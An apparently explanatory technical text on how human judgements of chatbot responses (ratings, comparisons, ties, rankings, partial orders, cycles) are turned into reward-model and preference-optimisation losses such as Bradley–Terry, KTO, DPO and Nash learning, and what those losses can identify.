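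None of these accounts makes A and B a definite tie, so the dispute matters less for a dataset than for philosophy. Kaufmann and colleagues found that many studies record pairs that are hard to compare as "equally preferable". But if A and B were equally preferable, correcting one misspelling would settle the choice, and the rater in the test denied that it would.

### Differences too small to notice

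The small-improvement argument assumes that ties are transitive, as a score requires. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped that assumption because people can't perceive arbitrarily small differences in value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can taste one grain, so every cup is as good as its neighbour. If ties were transitive, the first cup would be as good as the last, but a person who takes coffee without sugar clearly prefers the first. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, write that the usual assumption of weak orders implies "virtually perfect discriminating power".

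Luce's semiorders allow for imperfect discrimination. In the simplest version each item has a score, and a person prefers one item to another only if the gap is larger than a threshold δ, the just noticeable difference:

$$X \succ Y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad u(X) - u(Y) > \delta$$

Tutorials A, B, D and C have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. With an implausibly coarse threshold of 0.55, the rater prefers A to D, whose scores differ by 0.6, but can't separate A from B, which differ by 0.1, or B from D, which differ by 0.5. These preferences form a zigzag, one of the patterns that no ordinary score can represent. A score with a threshold can represent 183 of the 219 partial orders.

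It fails on only two patterns, which account for the other 36. One is a chain of three, A ≻ B ≻ C, with the fourth item, D, unordered relative to all of them. This fails because A is more than two thresholds above C, so D cannot be within one threshold of both. The other is two separate pairs, A ≻ B and C ≻ D. This fails because whichever of A and C has the higher score must also beat the loser of the other pair. Both patterns suggest that something besides poor discrimination leaves items unordered.

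Thresholds also weaken the small-improvement test. Suppose that B is slightly better than A, but by too little for the rater to notice. Correcting the misspelling may then make A+ noticeably better than A but not noticeably better than B. The rater's judgements would fail the test for a tie even though they all come from a single scale of value. If the threshold is constant, a second improvement can rule out this explanation. Suppose that A++ is noticeably better than A+, and so more than two thresholds above A. B is at most one threshold above A, so the rater should prefer A++ to B. If the rater still can't choose between them, a constant threshold can't be the reason.

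When items have several qualities, thresholds can even produce a cycle. In an example by George Schumm that the encyclopedia retells, a woman compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. Give the balls scores of 0, 1 or 2, and suppose that she notices only a gap of 2:

| Box | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

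She prefers box 1 to box 2 because she likes its red ball better and sees no difference between the boxes' other balls. For similar reasons, she prefers box 2 to box 3 and box 3 to box 1. The scores here are not part of Schumm's example. Each box's scores total 3, so a person who could see every difference and added up the scores would call the boxes equal.

It is debatable whether someone with cyclic preferences is irrational. The traditional argument that they are is the money pump. A collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents for each exchange until she has her original stamp back and less money. But this assumes that she can trade stamps for money and that, however much she has already paid, some further payment is still worth making. Only data can show how often raters' judgements contain cycles, ties or gaps.

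### What the numbers on a scale mean

A form that asks for a number doesn't settle what the number measures. The psychologist S. S. Stevens published a classification of scales in 1946 that is still standard, and Luce (1996) counts him among the forerunners of modern measurement theory. Scales differ in how far one can change the numbers without changing what they express:

| Scale | Permitted change | What stays the same | Example |
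|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any renaming | Whether two items are in the same class | Names of language models |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Which item is higher | Grades from "bad" to "excellent" |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive number and add a constant | How one difference compares with another | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | How many times larger one item is | Length |

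If the tutorials' numeric scores are on an interval scale, A's lead over D is six times its lead over B. But it is not meaningful to say that A, with 0.9, is nine times as good as C, with 0.1, because adding a constant to all the scores would change that ratio. If the scale is only ordinal, comparing the gaps is not meaningful either, and the four scores give only the ranking A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C.

Economists measure differences in value by asking about lotteries. Suppose that a rater would be equally happy to receive response B for certain or to take a gamble with a chance p of receiving A and otherwise C. Under the theory of expected utility that Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, developed, the score of B must then satisfy

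$$u(B) = p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(C)$$

With the tutorials' scores, p is 7/8 for B and 1/4 for D. These answers place B and D on an interval scale whose ends are A and C. The judgements are still relative, since the rater only compares things, but they carry cardinal information about how much better one response is than another because some of the comparisons involve gambles. A rater who ranks the four responses without gambles gives no cardinal information.

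Averaging needs at least an interval scale, because on an ordinal scale the choice of numbers can determine which response has the higher mean. Suppose two raters grade A and B from 1 to 5. They disagree about A, the blunt response, and give it 1 and 5, while B gets 3 and 4. B has the higher mean, 3.5 against 3. Counting the top grade as 10 instead of 5 keeps the grades in the same order, so it is equally valid on an ordinal scale, but A's mean is now 5.5 and B's is still 3.5.

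With an interval scale, multiplying all grades by a positive number and adding a constant can't reverse the order of two means. Comparing means also requires the raters to use the same scale, so that a step from 3 to 4 is worth the same for each rater, and nothing on the form guarantees that. When the number of raters is odd, the median depends only on the order of the grades, so the choice of numbers doesn't matter, but it ignores how strongly anyone felt.

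### Converting absolute judgements to relative ones, and back

Sorting turns scores or grades into a ranking, with ties between responses that have the same mark. Different sets of marks can produce the same ranking. There are 16 ways to give four responses binary labels, but they produce only 15 orders, because "all good" and "all bad" both become a four-way tie. On a three-grade scale, the 81 possible sets of grades produce only 51 orders. Each of the 14 two-tier orders could have come from "good" and "fair", "good" and "bad", or "fair" and "bad".

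The opposite conversion, from a ranking to binary labels, needs information that the ranking lacks. Given only A ≻ B ≻ D ≻ C, a developer could draw the line between positive and negative labels in five places: above A, below C, or in any of the three gaps between adjacent items. *Multilabel classification via calibrated label ranking* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2008) describes the difficulty as the lack of a natural zero point. For example, a ranking of all possible topics for a news article does not determine which topics the article is about.

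*What is a decision problem?* (Colorni and Tsoukiàs, 2023) defines a relative judgement as one that compares items with each other, and an absolute judgement as one that compares them with an external norm. These definitions suggest that if the norm is added to the list of items, one ranking can contain both kinds of judgement.

Fürnkranz and colleagues do this with an artificial label, λ₀, which ranks below the relevant topics and above the irrelevant ones. Suppose an article is about topics A and B, but not C and D. The training data then contain A ≻ λ₀, B ≻ λ₀, λ₀ ≻ C and λ₀ ≻ D, and the four preferences that follow from these, such as A ≻ C. If someone has also ranked A above B, the data include that preference too. Any method that learns rankings from pairs can train on these data. For a new article, the trained model predicts a ranking of all five labels, and the topics above λ₀ are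 the ones it predicts to be relevant.

Ranking by pairwise comparison trains one predictor for every pair of labels, so adding λ₀ gives each original label an extra predictor that compares it with λ₀. Fürnkranz and colleagues prove that, if the learning method treats positive and negative examples alike, these extra predictors are the same as those in the older approach, which decides separately whether each label is relevant. The older approach cannot correct an error in one of these predictors, but in the combined system the other predictors' votes also affect where a label ranks and may outweigh the error. The combined system needs more training, since each article serves as an example for many pairs. In tests on text, images and gene data, it compared favourably with separate decisions. Brinker and Hüllermeier's *Case-based Multilabel Ranking* uses a virtual label in the same way but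 permits ties in the ranking.

For four items, the extra label raises the number of possible total orders from 24 to 5 × 24 = 120. This label is also the line in the tutorials' mixed form. When a rater judges a chatbot's responses, the line could mean "good enough to send", and a reward model could reserve positive scores for responses above it. Like a grade, the line would make responses to different prompts partly comparable if the standard is the same for all prompts. But it would not show how far above the line a response is, so a rater who thinks response B barely passes and one who admires it could give the same ranking with the line in the same place.

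## How each form becomes a training loss

To train on any of these judgements, developers need a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the record. Training changes the model's parameters step by step to lower the loss. For most of the losses below, developers choose a probability model, a formula that turns the scores r(x, y) into the chance of each judgement the rater could have given. The loss for one record is minus the natural logarithm of the chance this formula gives the rater's actual judgement. A chance of 1 gives a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the chance approaches 0.

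Each formula adds assumptions that no rater stated. To compare them, suppose that a reward model currently scores the blunt response A at 2, the kind response B at 1 and the general advice D at 0. Most of the formulas use the logistic function, which turns any number into a chance:

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

It gives 0.5 at t = 0, 0.73 at 1 and 0.88 at 2.

### Judgements of single responses

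For thumbs up and thumbs down, the usual probability model sets the chance of a thumbs up to σ(r). Response B, with a score of 1, then has a 73 per cent chance of a thumbs up. The loss is 0.31 if the rater gives one and 1.31 if not. The model also assumes a common zero point, so that a score of 0 means an even chance of approval for every prompt and every rater. If a strict rater and a lenient one agree on how good B is but press different buttons, the model treats the difference as noise.

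Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train the language model directly on binary labels, without a reward model. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In place of a reward, KTO uses the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response:

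$$h(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The reference point z₀ is the average of h over the model's own responses to the prompt. The losses are

$$\lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(\beta(h - z_0))] \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_U\,[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - h))]$$

for desirable and undesirable responses respectively. If β is 0.5, h is 3 and z₀ is 1, a response costs 0.27 if its label is "desirable" and 0.73 if it is "undesirable" (with both weights λ at 1). Computing z₀ exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the response to another prompt and averaging h over these mismatched pairs. They replace a negative average with zero.

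Unlike the ordinary logistic loss, KTO's loss has an upper limit. When β(h − z₀) is −5 for a desirable response, a value that strongly contradicts the label, the gradient of the logistic loss is about 150 times as large as that of KTO's. KTO therefore almost ignores very hard examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage when the label is wrong, but concede that KTO may also ignore hard examples whose labels are correct.

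The two weights let developers treat good and bad responses differently. In prospect theory's experiments with money, the median person gave losses 2.25 times the weight of gains. KTO's weights are equal by default, so it has no such loss aversion. When the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples differ, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the desirable examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, each desirable example would count 10 to 15 times as much as each undesirable one. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving the undesirable examples more total weight.

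KTO can also use comparisons if developers label each winner desirable and each loser undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues call the assumption behind these labels naive. If a rater preferred A to B, developers would label B undesirable, even though the rater in the story example gave both a thumbs up.

For ordinal grades, the standard choice is a cumulative-threshold model. It places cut-off points ζ₁, ζ₂ and so on along the line of scores and sets

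$$P(\text{grade} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - r(x,y))$$

The chance of one particular grade is the difference between two neighbouring values of this formula. With the tutorials' grades −, 0 and +, and cut-offs at −1 and 1, the chances are:

| Response | Score | Grade − | Grade 0 | Grade + |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| B | 1 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| D | 0 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

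If the rater gives A a +, the loss is 0.31. For a 0 the loss would be 1.51, and for a − it would be 3.05, so the loss reflects the order of the grades. Training also fits the cut-offs, so nobody has to decide in advance whether the step from − to 0 equals the step from 0 to +. But the model assumes that all raters share the same cut-offs.

For numeric ratings, the usual loss is the squared error, (r(x, y) − rating)². If the rater gives A 0.9 and the model predicts 0.7, the loss is 0.04. Doubling the error quadruples the loss. Apart from constants, the recipe gives this loss if each rating equals the score plus bell-curve noise of the same size for every response. The prediction that minimizes the total loss for a response is the mean of its ratings, so squared error, like averaging, requires an interval scale that all raters share. If two raters give a response 1 and 5, the best prediction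 is 3, a rating neither gave.

### Comparisons of two responses

The Bradley–Terry model makes the chance of each choice depend only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, place this formula among random utility models. In these models, a person's impression of each item is its true score plus noise, and the person picks the item that makes the better impression. Noise that follows the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, gives the logistic formula. Normally distributed noise gives a very similar formula, due to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone.

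Bradley–Terry requires consistent win rates as well as a consistent order. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats D 73 per cent of the time, both score gaps are 1, so the gap between A and D is 2 and A must beat D 88 per cent of the time. Raters who chose A over D only 75 per cent of the time would still rank the three consistently, but no set of scores could reproduce all three percentages.

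A single score also doesn't show whether raters disagreed about a middling response or all found it mediocre. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, though it still trains on pairs. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. Suppose A has a 70 per cent chance of a 3 and otherwise gets a 2, while B has a 20 per cent chance of a 3 and otherwise gets a 2. The chance that A beats B is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Pairs alone do not show which ratings mean "good", so the loss can combine these relative judgements with absolute labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for single responses. Training on the labels concentrates the probability in the matching part of the scale.

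### Direct preference optimisation

DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss without a reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the derivation. For any reward r, the language model that best balances that reward against RLHF's penalty for leaving the starting model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β h(x, y) + β log Z(x), where h is the log-ratio that KTO also uses. The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from their difference, and the loss for a winner y_w and a loser y_l becomes

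$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(x,y_w) - \beta\, h(x,y_l)\big)$$

With β at 0.1, a loss of 0.31 corresponds to a gap of 1, which requires the winner's probability to rise by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the loser's. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its word pieces, so for two responses of 200 pieces each, a relative change of 5 per cent per piece is enough. The loss depends only on the gap, so it can also fall while the winner becomes less likely, if the loser's probability falls faster.

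DPO's result also depends on the starting model. If a share γ of raters prefers y_w, the ideal solution satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, but the starting model is twice as likely to write B. With β at 1, the trained model will still write B more often, by 4 to 3. Ethayarajh and colleagues present this as DPO's worst case. At β = 0.1, the starting model would have to favour B by about 58 to 1 for the trained model to still write B more often.

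Most datasets contain one judgement per pair, so γ appears to be 1 and the ideal ratio appears infinite. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) avoids this with a squared loss that, in Raheja and Pochhi's version, is lowest when the gap βh(x, y_w) − βh(x, y_l) is 1. A gap of 2 gives the same loss as a gap of 0.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that replacing rewards with log-ratios does not depend on the Bradley–Terry formula. The same substitution works in any loss that uses only the difference between two rewards, including losses for graded comparisons and ties.

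### Degrees of preference

When raters say how much better one response is, developers have to decide what "much better" should do to the loss. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin m from the gap between the scores:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

According to *Beyond Binary Preferences*, one set of margins Meta tried was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the loss is the ordinary 0.31 for "negligibly better", 0.69 for "slightly better" and 2.13 for "significantly better".

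Another dataset, HelpSteer2, came with a loss that multiplies the ordinary one by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. This is the same as entering a strong preference three times, so one rater's strong opinion counts as much evidence as three raters' mild agreement, although the two are different facts.

Other developers have used soft labels, which treat each grade as a probability, for example 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest. The loss is then lowest at a specific gap for each grade, here about 2.9 for the strongest and 0.6 for the weakest. With the ordinary loss and the two variants above, a wider gap always lowers the loss, even for a negligible preference.

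*Beyond Binary Preferences* objects that developers pick all these numbers by hand and that the losses lack a model of how people assign grades. For example, if σ(gap − m) in the margin loss were the probability of each grade, the probabilities of all eight possible answers (four grades in favour of each response) would have to add up to 1. For two equally good responses, they add up to 1.87.

The paper's remedy is to apply the cumulative-threshold model to the difference between two scores instead of to a single score. With cut-offs at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and a gap of 1 between A and B, the chances are:

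| Rater's answer | Chance |
|---|---|
| A is much better | 0.27 |
| A is slightly better | 0.35 |
| About equal | 0.20 |
| B is slightly better | 0.14 |
| B is much better | 0.05 |

Training fits the cut-offs along with the scores. But once every training example lies between the right cut-offs, scaling up all scores and cut-offs together always lowers the loss further, so the paper adds a penalty on large cut-offs. On 448 held-out comparisons with seven levels, a reward model trained this way predicted the exact level 29.7 per cent of the time and came within one level 72.5 per cent of the time. Models trained with margins, multipliers or soft labels reached at most 16.1 and 48.7 per cent, even after the researchers fitted cut-offs to those models' scores. A reward model therefore seems to need strength in its loss from the start to predict it well. These results don't show whether such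 a model trains a better chatbot.

### Ties

Bradley–Terry assigns zero probability to a tie, even between two responses with the same score. Many developers therefore discard ties. Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Llama 3, who removed pairs of similar responses before training with DPO. Two older extensions of Bradley–Terry allow ties to be kept.

Rao and Kupper's 1967 model assumes that raters can't perceive small differences. The better response wins only if the perceived gap exceeds a threshold α, so the chance that y beats y′ falls from σ(gap) to σ(gap − α), and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The model adds noise to the idea behind Luce's semiorders, and it is the cumulative-threshold model with two cut-offs, at −α and α.

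Davidson's model, from 1970, writes each response's strength as λ = e^r and gives

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \lambda' + \nu\sqrt{\lambda\lambda'}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{\lambda\lambda'}}{\lambda + \lambda' + \nu\sqrt{\lambda\lambda'}}$$

The tie parameter ν sets how common ties are. Chen and colleagues write 2ν where this version has ν. The table shows the chances for A and B, whose scores differ by 1, when ν = 1. At that value, two responses with equal scores would tie a third of the time, and the Rao–Kupper threshold in the table is chosen to match that rate.

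| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.73 | – | 0.27 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Rao–Kupper, α = 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The difference matters when ties are discarded. Under Davidson's model, the odds of A winning rather than B are e to 1, or 2.7 to 1, just as in Bradley–Terry, so fitting Bradley–Terry to the remaining pairs would still give a gap of 1. Under Rao and Kupper's model, the odds are 3.7 to 1, and the same fit would give an inflated gap of 1.3.

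Chen and colleagues put both models into DPO. Training widens the gap between the two responses' scores when a pair has a winner, and moves it towards zero when the pair is a tie. Results got worse when they added near-ties to ordinary DPO with the slightly better text marked as the winner, but not when they used the new losses. However, the ties came from automatic scores, not from people who had called two texts equal. Both models also treat a tie as evidence that two responses have similar scores, which is wrong if the rater chose a tie because accuracy and kindness can't be compared.

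### Rankings of several responses

For a total order, the Plackett–Luce model uses e^r as each response's parameter and multiplies the chances of successive choices. The chance of the order A ≻ B ≻ D is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0} \times \frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^0} = 0.67 \times 0.73 = 0.49$$

and the loss is 0.72. If the rater picked only the best response and left the others unranked, developers could use the first factor alone, for a loss of 0.41.

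The model assumes that the odds between two responses do not depend on which others are available. Suppose A and B have equal scores, so each comes first half the time. If the developers add a copy of B with one comma changed, the model gives each of the three a one-in-three chance of coming first. A's chance falls from a half to a third, even though a rater who prefers A to B would presumably prefer A to both versions of B. This could easily happen with language models, which often produce near-duplicates when they answer the same prompt several times.

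Developers can instead split the ranking into pairs and use the Bradley–Terry loss on each. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, whose raters ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, giving up to 36 pairs per ranking.

These pairs are not independent, though adding up their losses treats them as if they were. If a rater ranks A above B and B above D, A must also rank above D. If A, B and D have scores of 2, 1 and 0, independent comparisons would have a 13 per cent chance of forming a cycle, which is impossible in a ranking. The probability that all three pairs match the correct order is 0.47 if the comparisons are independent, compared with 0.49 under Plackett–Luce.

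Ranking three responses produces only three pairs, so treating them as separate comparisons makes little difference, but ranking nine produces 36, which greatly overstates the evidence. If a rater misreads one response and ranks it last instead of first, 8 of the 36 pairs are wrong. The prompt also counts 36 times as much as one with a single comparison, unless the developers divide the total loss by the number of pairs. If they shuffle the pairs across the whole dataset, the model trains on each response eight times in one pass, which makes the response easier to memorise. Processing all the pairs from one ranking in the same training step avoids that repetition.

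### Pairs that the rater left unordered

The simplest way to train on a partial order is to use only the pairs that the rater ordered. The tutorials' partial order leaves A and B unordered, so no term in the loss directly depends on the gap between them. Storing them instead as "equally preferable", with a 50 per cent chance for each side, gives a loss that is lowest when the gap is zero.

Leaving the pair out keeps the training data consistent with the rater's answer, but the trained model still doesn't reflect that answer, because it gives each response a single score and therefore ranks or ties every pair (a weak order). The difference in score between A and B may come from what raters preferred in other comparisons, perhaps kind responses, and reinforcement learning will act on it just as it would on a difference that a rater had confirmed.

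A model can also abstain from ranking some pairs, as Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2010 for predicting partial orders. In a simple version, it ranks one response above another only if it gives that preference a high enough probability, say 80 per cent. Under Bradley–Terry this means a score gap of more than 1.39, so with the scores 2, 1 and 0 the model would rank A above D and abstain on the other two pairs. But a single score with a fixed threshold always produces a semiorder, so it cannot represent some partial orders. The model also abstains only when scores are close, whereas a rater may refuse to compare two very different responses.

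If the probabilities come from a separate predictor for each pair, abstaining is not restricted to semiorders, but the result may not be an order. For example, the model might assign a probability of 85 per cent to A over B and to B over D, but only 70 per cent to A over D, and so abstain on that last pair. Developers then have to add the missing preference or withdraw one of the others. Abstention helps most when a person reads the ranking, because standard reinforcement learning still needs a number for every response.

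The remaining option is to learn several scores, which Benavoli and Azzimonti treat as a case of conflicting utilities. In one simple version, the chance that a response is preferred is the product of its chances of winning on each score. Take the earlier values for accuracy and kindness, multiplied by ten, so that A has 9 and 3 and B has 6 and 9:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(3)\,\sigma(-6) = 0.002, \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-3)\,\sigma(6) = 0.05$$

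The remaining 95 per cent is the chance that neither is preferred, so an "incomparable" label adds only 0.05 to the loss. B against the original D, with 2 and 2, still comes out at 0.98. This loss requires data in which raters could say "incomparable", and developers must choose the number of scores.

### Learning the pairwise relation itself

None of the losses so far can represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to D and D to A. Some researchers therefore drop the score for each response and learn a function of two responses. The most direct method gives both texts to a language model and trains it to predict the winner. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the prediction can depend on which text comes first, and that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses. Nine responses need at least 36 runs of the model, compared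 with nine for a reward model.

Their own general preference model needs only nine. It gives each response a list of numbers and computes a preference score from two lists. In the smallest version each response has two numbers, a and b, and

$$s(y \succ y') = a\,b' - b\,a', \qquad P(y \succ y') = \sigma(s)$$

Swapping the responses changes only the sign of s. The loss is −log σ(s) for the response that won, as in Bradley–Terry. If b is 1 for every response, s is the difference a − a′, and the model becomes Bradley–Terry.

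To see how it can represent a cycle, treat each response's two numbers as a point on a circle. The preference score of one response over another is the sine of the angle from the first to the second. If A, B and D are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, A beats B, B beats D and D beats A, each with a preference score of 0.87 and a probability of 0.70. Larger versions use several such circles, with weights that depend on the prompt.

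Zhang and colleagues tested this on four datasets that they built to contain cycles, such as one where honesty is preferred to truthfulness, truthfulness to helpfulness, and helpfulness to honesty. Their model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry models were right on between 50 and 62.9 per cent. Zhang and colleagues compare those results to random guessing, but a ranking can get at most two of the three pairs in such a cycle right, so a model that gives each response a single score can reach only about 67 per cent. The test shows that their model can represent cycles, but it did not measure how often cycles occur in people's judgements.

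A general preference model can also fit better than Bradley–Terry when preferences are transitive. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits a set of pairwise preferences into a linear part and a cyclic part, and notes that preferences with a cyclic part may still be transitive. Suppose A, B and D have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and we add 0.5 to the gap for A over B, B over D and D over A. The gaps for A over B, B over D and A over D all become 1.5. The ranking is unchanged, but Bradley–Terry would require the gap for A over D to be 3, the sum of the other two. A better fit from a general preference model may therefore mean only that the gaps are not additive.

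*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a cycle together with one response that beats everything in it, such as three mediocre answers and an excellent one. The two-number version can't represent this, because a response on the circle beats only those within the half-circle ahead of it, and three responses that fit into a half-circle can't form a cycle. Using more numbers per response helps, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of them, some cycle can't be represented together with an overall winner. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' proof that their model can represent any set of pairwise preferences, because that proof lets the number of values per response grow with the number of responses.

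Huang and colleagues' solution is to put both parts into one loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(C_1\,[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)] + C_2\, s(y_w \succ y_l)\big)$$

C₁ and C₂ are fixed weights. If both are 1, the excellent answer can have a reward of 2 and the others 0. If the cyclic part never exceeds 1, the excellent answer then beats each of the others by at least 1, and the others can still beat one another in a cycle.

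A model of pairs scores one response against another, so it doesn't by itself give reinforcement learning a response to aim for. Zhang and colleagues average each response's preference scores against other responses that the language model wrote for the same prompt. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a general preference model as its training signal. Averaging gives each response a single number, but that number depends on which other responses it is compared with. In the symmetrical cycle of A, B and D, each response beats one of the other two and loses to the other by the same amount, so all three averages are zero.

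*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) changes the goal instead. It treats training as a game between two language models that answer the same prompt, and each model's payoff is the chance that a rater prefers its answer. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a model that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In the cycle, a model that always wrote A would lose 70 per cent of its games to one that always wrote D. The equilibrium is to write each of the three responses a third of the time. If one response beats all others, the equilibrium is to always write that one.

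Like ordinary RLHF, the method penalizes moving away from the starting model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that this penalty makes the equilibrium unique. During training, the opponent is a mixture of the current model and the starting model, so every update needs an opponent as well as a prompt.

Kaufmann and colleagues note that the approach doesn't require preferences to be transitive, as formulas based on score differences do. But developers lose the score that each response would have on its own. They can't set a minimum score below which the chatbot should decline to answer, and "better" always means better than a particular set of alternatives. Preference in the game is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers one answer to another, so a cycle may come from raters whose rankings differ but are each consistent. If a third of raters hold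 A ≻ B ≻ D, a third B ≻ D ≻ A and a third D ≻ A ≻ B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to D and two thirds D to A.

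## What can be recovered from ratings and from comparisons

A trained reward model gives every response a definite score, even if other scores would have fitted the judgements equally well. Scores are identifiable if unlimited data of a given form would rule out all the alternatives. Usually some alternatives remain, but *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that this is harmless if they all lead to the same result in use. To pick the best response to each prompt, a developer only needs to know the order of the responses. But the order doesn't show how much kindness is worth giving up for a gain in accuracy.

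### A constant for each prompt

Suppose again that a reward model scores the blunt response A at 2, the kind response B at 1 and the general advice D at 0. Subtracting 10 from all three gives −8, −9 and −10, and every gap stays the same. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the gaps, so it predicts the same choices as before. The same is true of any amount b(x) that depends on the prompt alone:

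$$\sigma\big([r(x,y)+b(x)]-[r(x,y')+b(x)]\big)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)$$

Rankings have the same limitation. In the Plackett–Luce model, adding b(x) to every response's reward multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same number, which cancels. So neither comparisons nor rankings of the responses to one prompt can show that all of them are bad.

The usual reply is that the constant b(x) has no effect on the language model. In the formula for the best model under RLHF's penalty, adding b(x) to the reward multiplies both e^(r/β) and the total Z(x) by e^(b(x)/β), so the factor cancels and the probabilities don't change. The constant makes no difference without the penalty either. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that two reward functions rank all language models identically exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant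 for each prompt. Every model responds to every prompt, so the constants add the same amount to each model's total reward.

The constant does matter when a developer compares a score with a fixed threshold or with scores from other prompts. A chatbot that sends its best draft only if the score is above 0 would send A if it scored 2 but withhold it if it scored −8. The constant can also change which responses developers keep when they select the highest-scoring ones from a mixed set of prompts, and it can change how the average reward on legal questions compares with the average on medical ones.

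If one of the responses is a refusal to answer, raters can compare the others with it. Developers can then set the refusal's score to 0 for every prompt, much as the artificial label in calibrated label ranking marks the line between relevant and irrelevant topics. In Skalse and colleagues' setting, where an agent takes a sequence of actions, comparisons with an empty sequence also fix the zero point, because an empty sequence earns no reward by definition. But a refusal may be much worse for someone who needs first aid than for someone who wants a recipe. Since a score of 0 would mean "no better than refusing", it wouldn't represent the same quality on every prompt.

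Comparisons across prompts, like those that Bansal and colleagues collected, can reduce the separate constants to a single one. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave less uncertainty about a reward than demonstrations or corrections do. This result depends on allowing comparisons between any two sequences of actions, including those with different starting points, which correspond to different prompts. The paper's corrections pair only sequences with the same starting point. Standard preference data have the same restriction, so by the paper's definitions they rule out no more reward functions than corrections do.

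### Measuring strength by how often raters agree

Raters don't always make the same choice, and under the Bradley–Terry model this inconsistency is useful. If p is the share of comparisons that y wins against y′, the model implies

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y')=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if raters choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, A's score is 1 point higher than B's, and if they choose it 99 per cent of the time, A's score is 4.6 points higher. Raters who never made a mistake would choose A every time, whether its lead was 1 or 100. Skalse and colleagues note that noisy choices can therefore provide more information about the scores than perfect ones.

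If each response counts as one complete sequence of actions with one total reward, their results imply the following:

| Unlimited data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| An exact score for each response | Nothing |
| Choices with Bradley–Terry noise of a known size | A constant |
| Choices between gambles over responses | A constant and the unit |
| Choices without mistakes | Everything except the order |

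This table assumes that raters can compare responses to different prompts. If they can't, each prompt has its own constant and, for gambles, its own unit.

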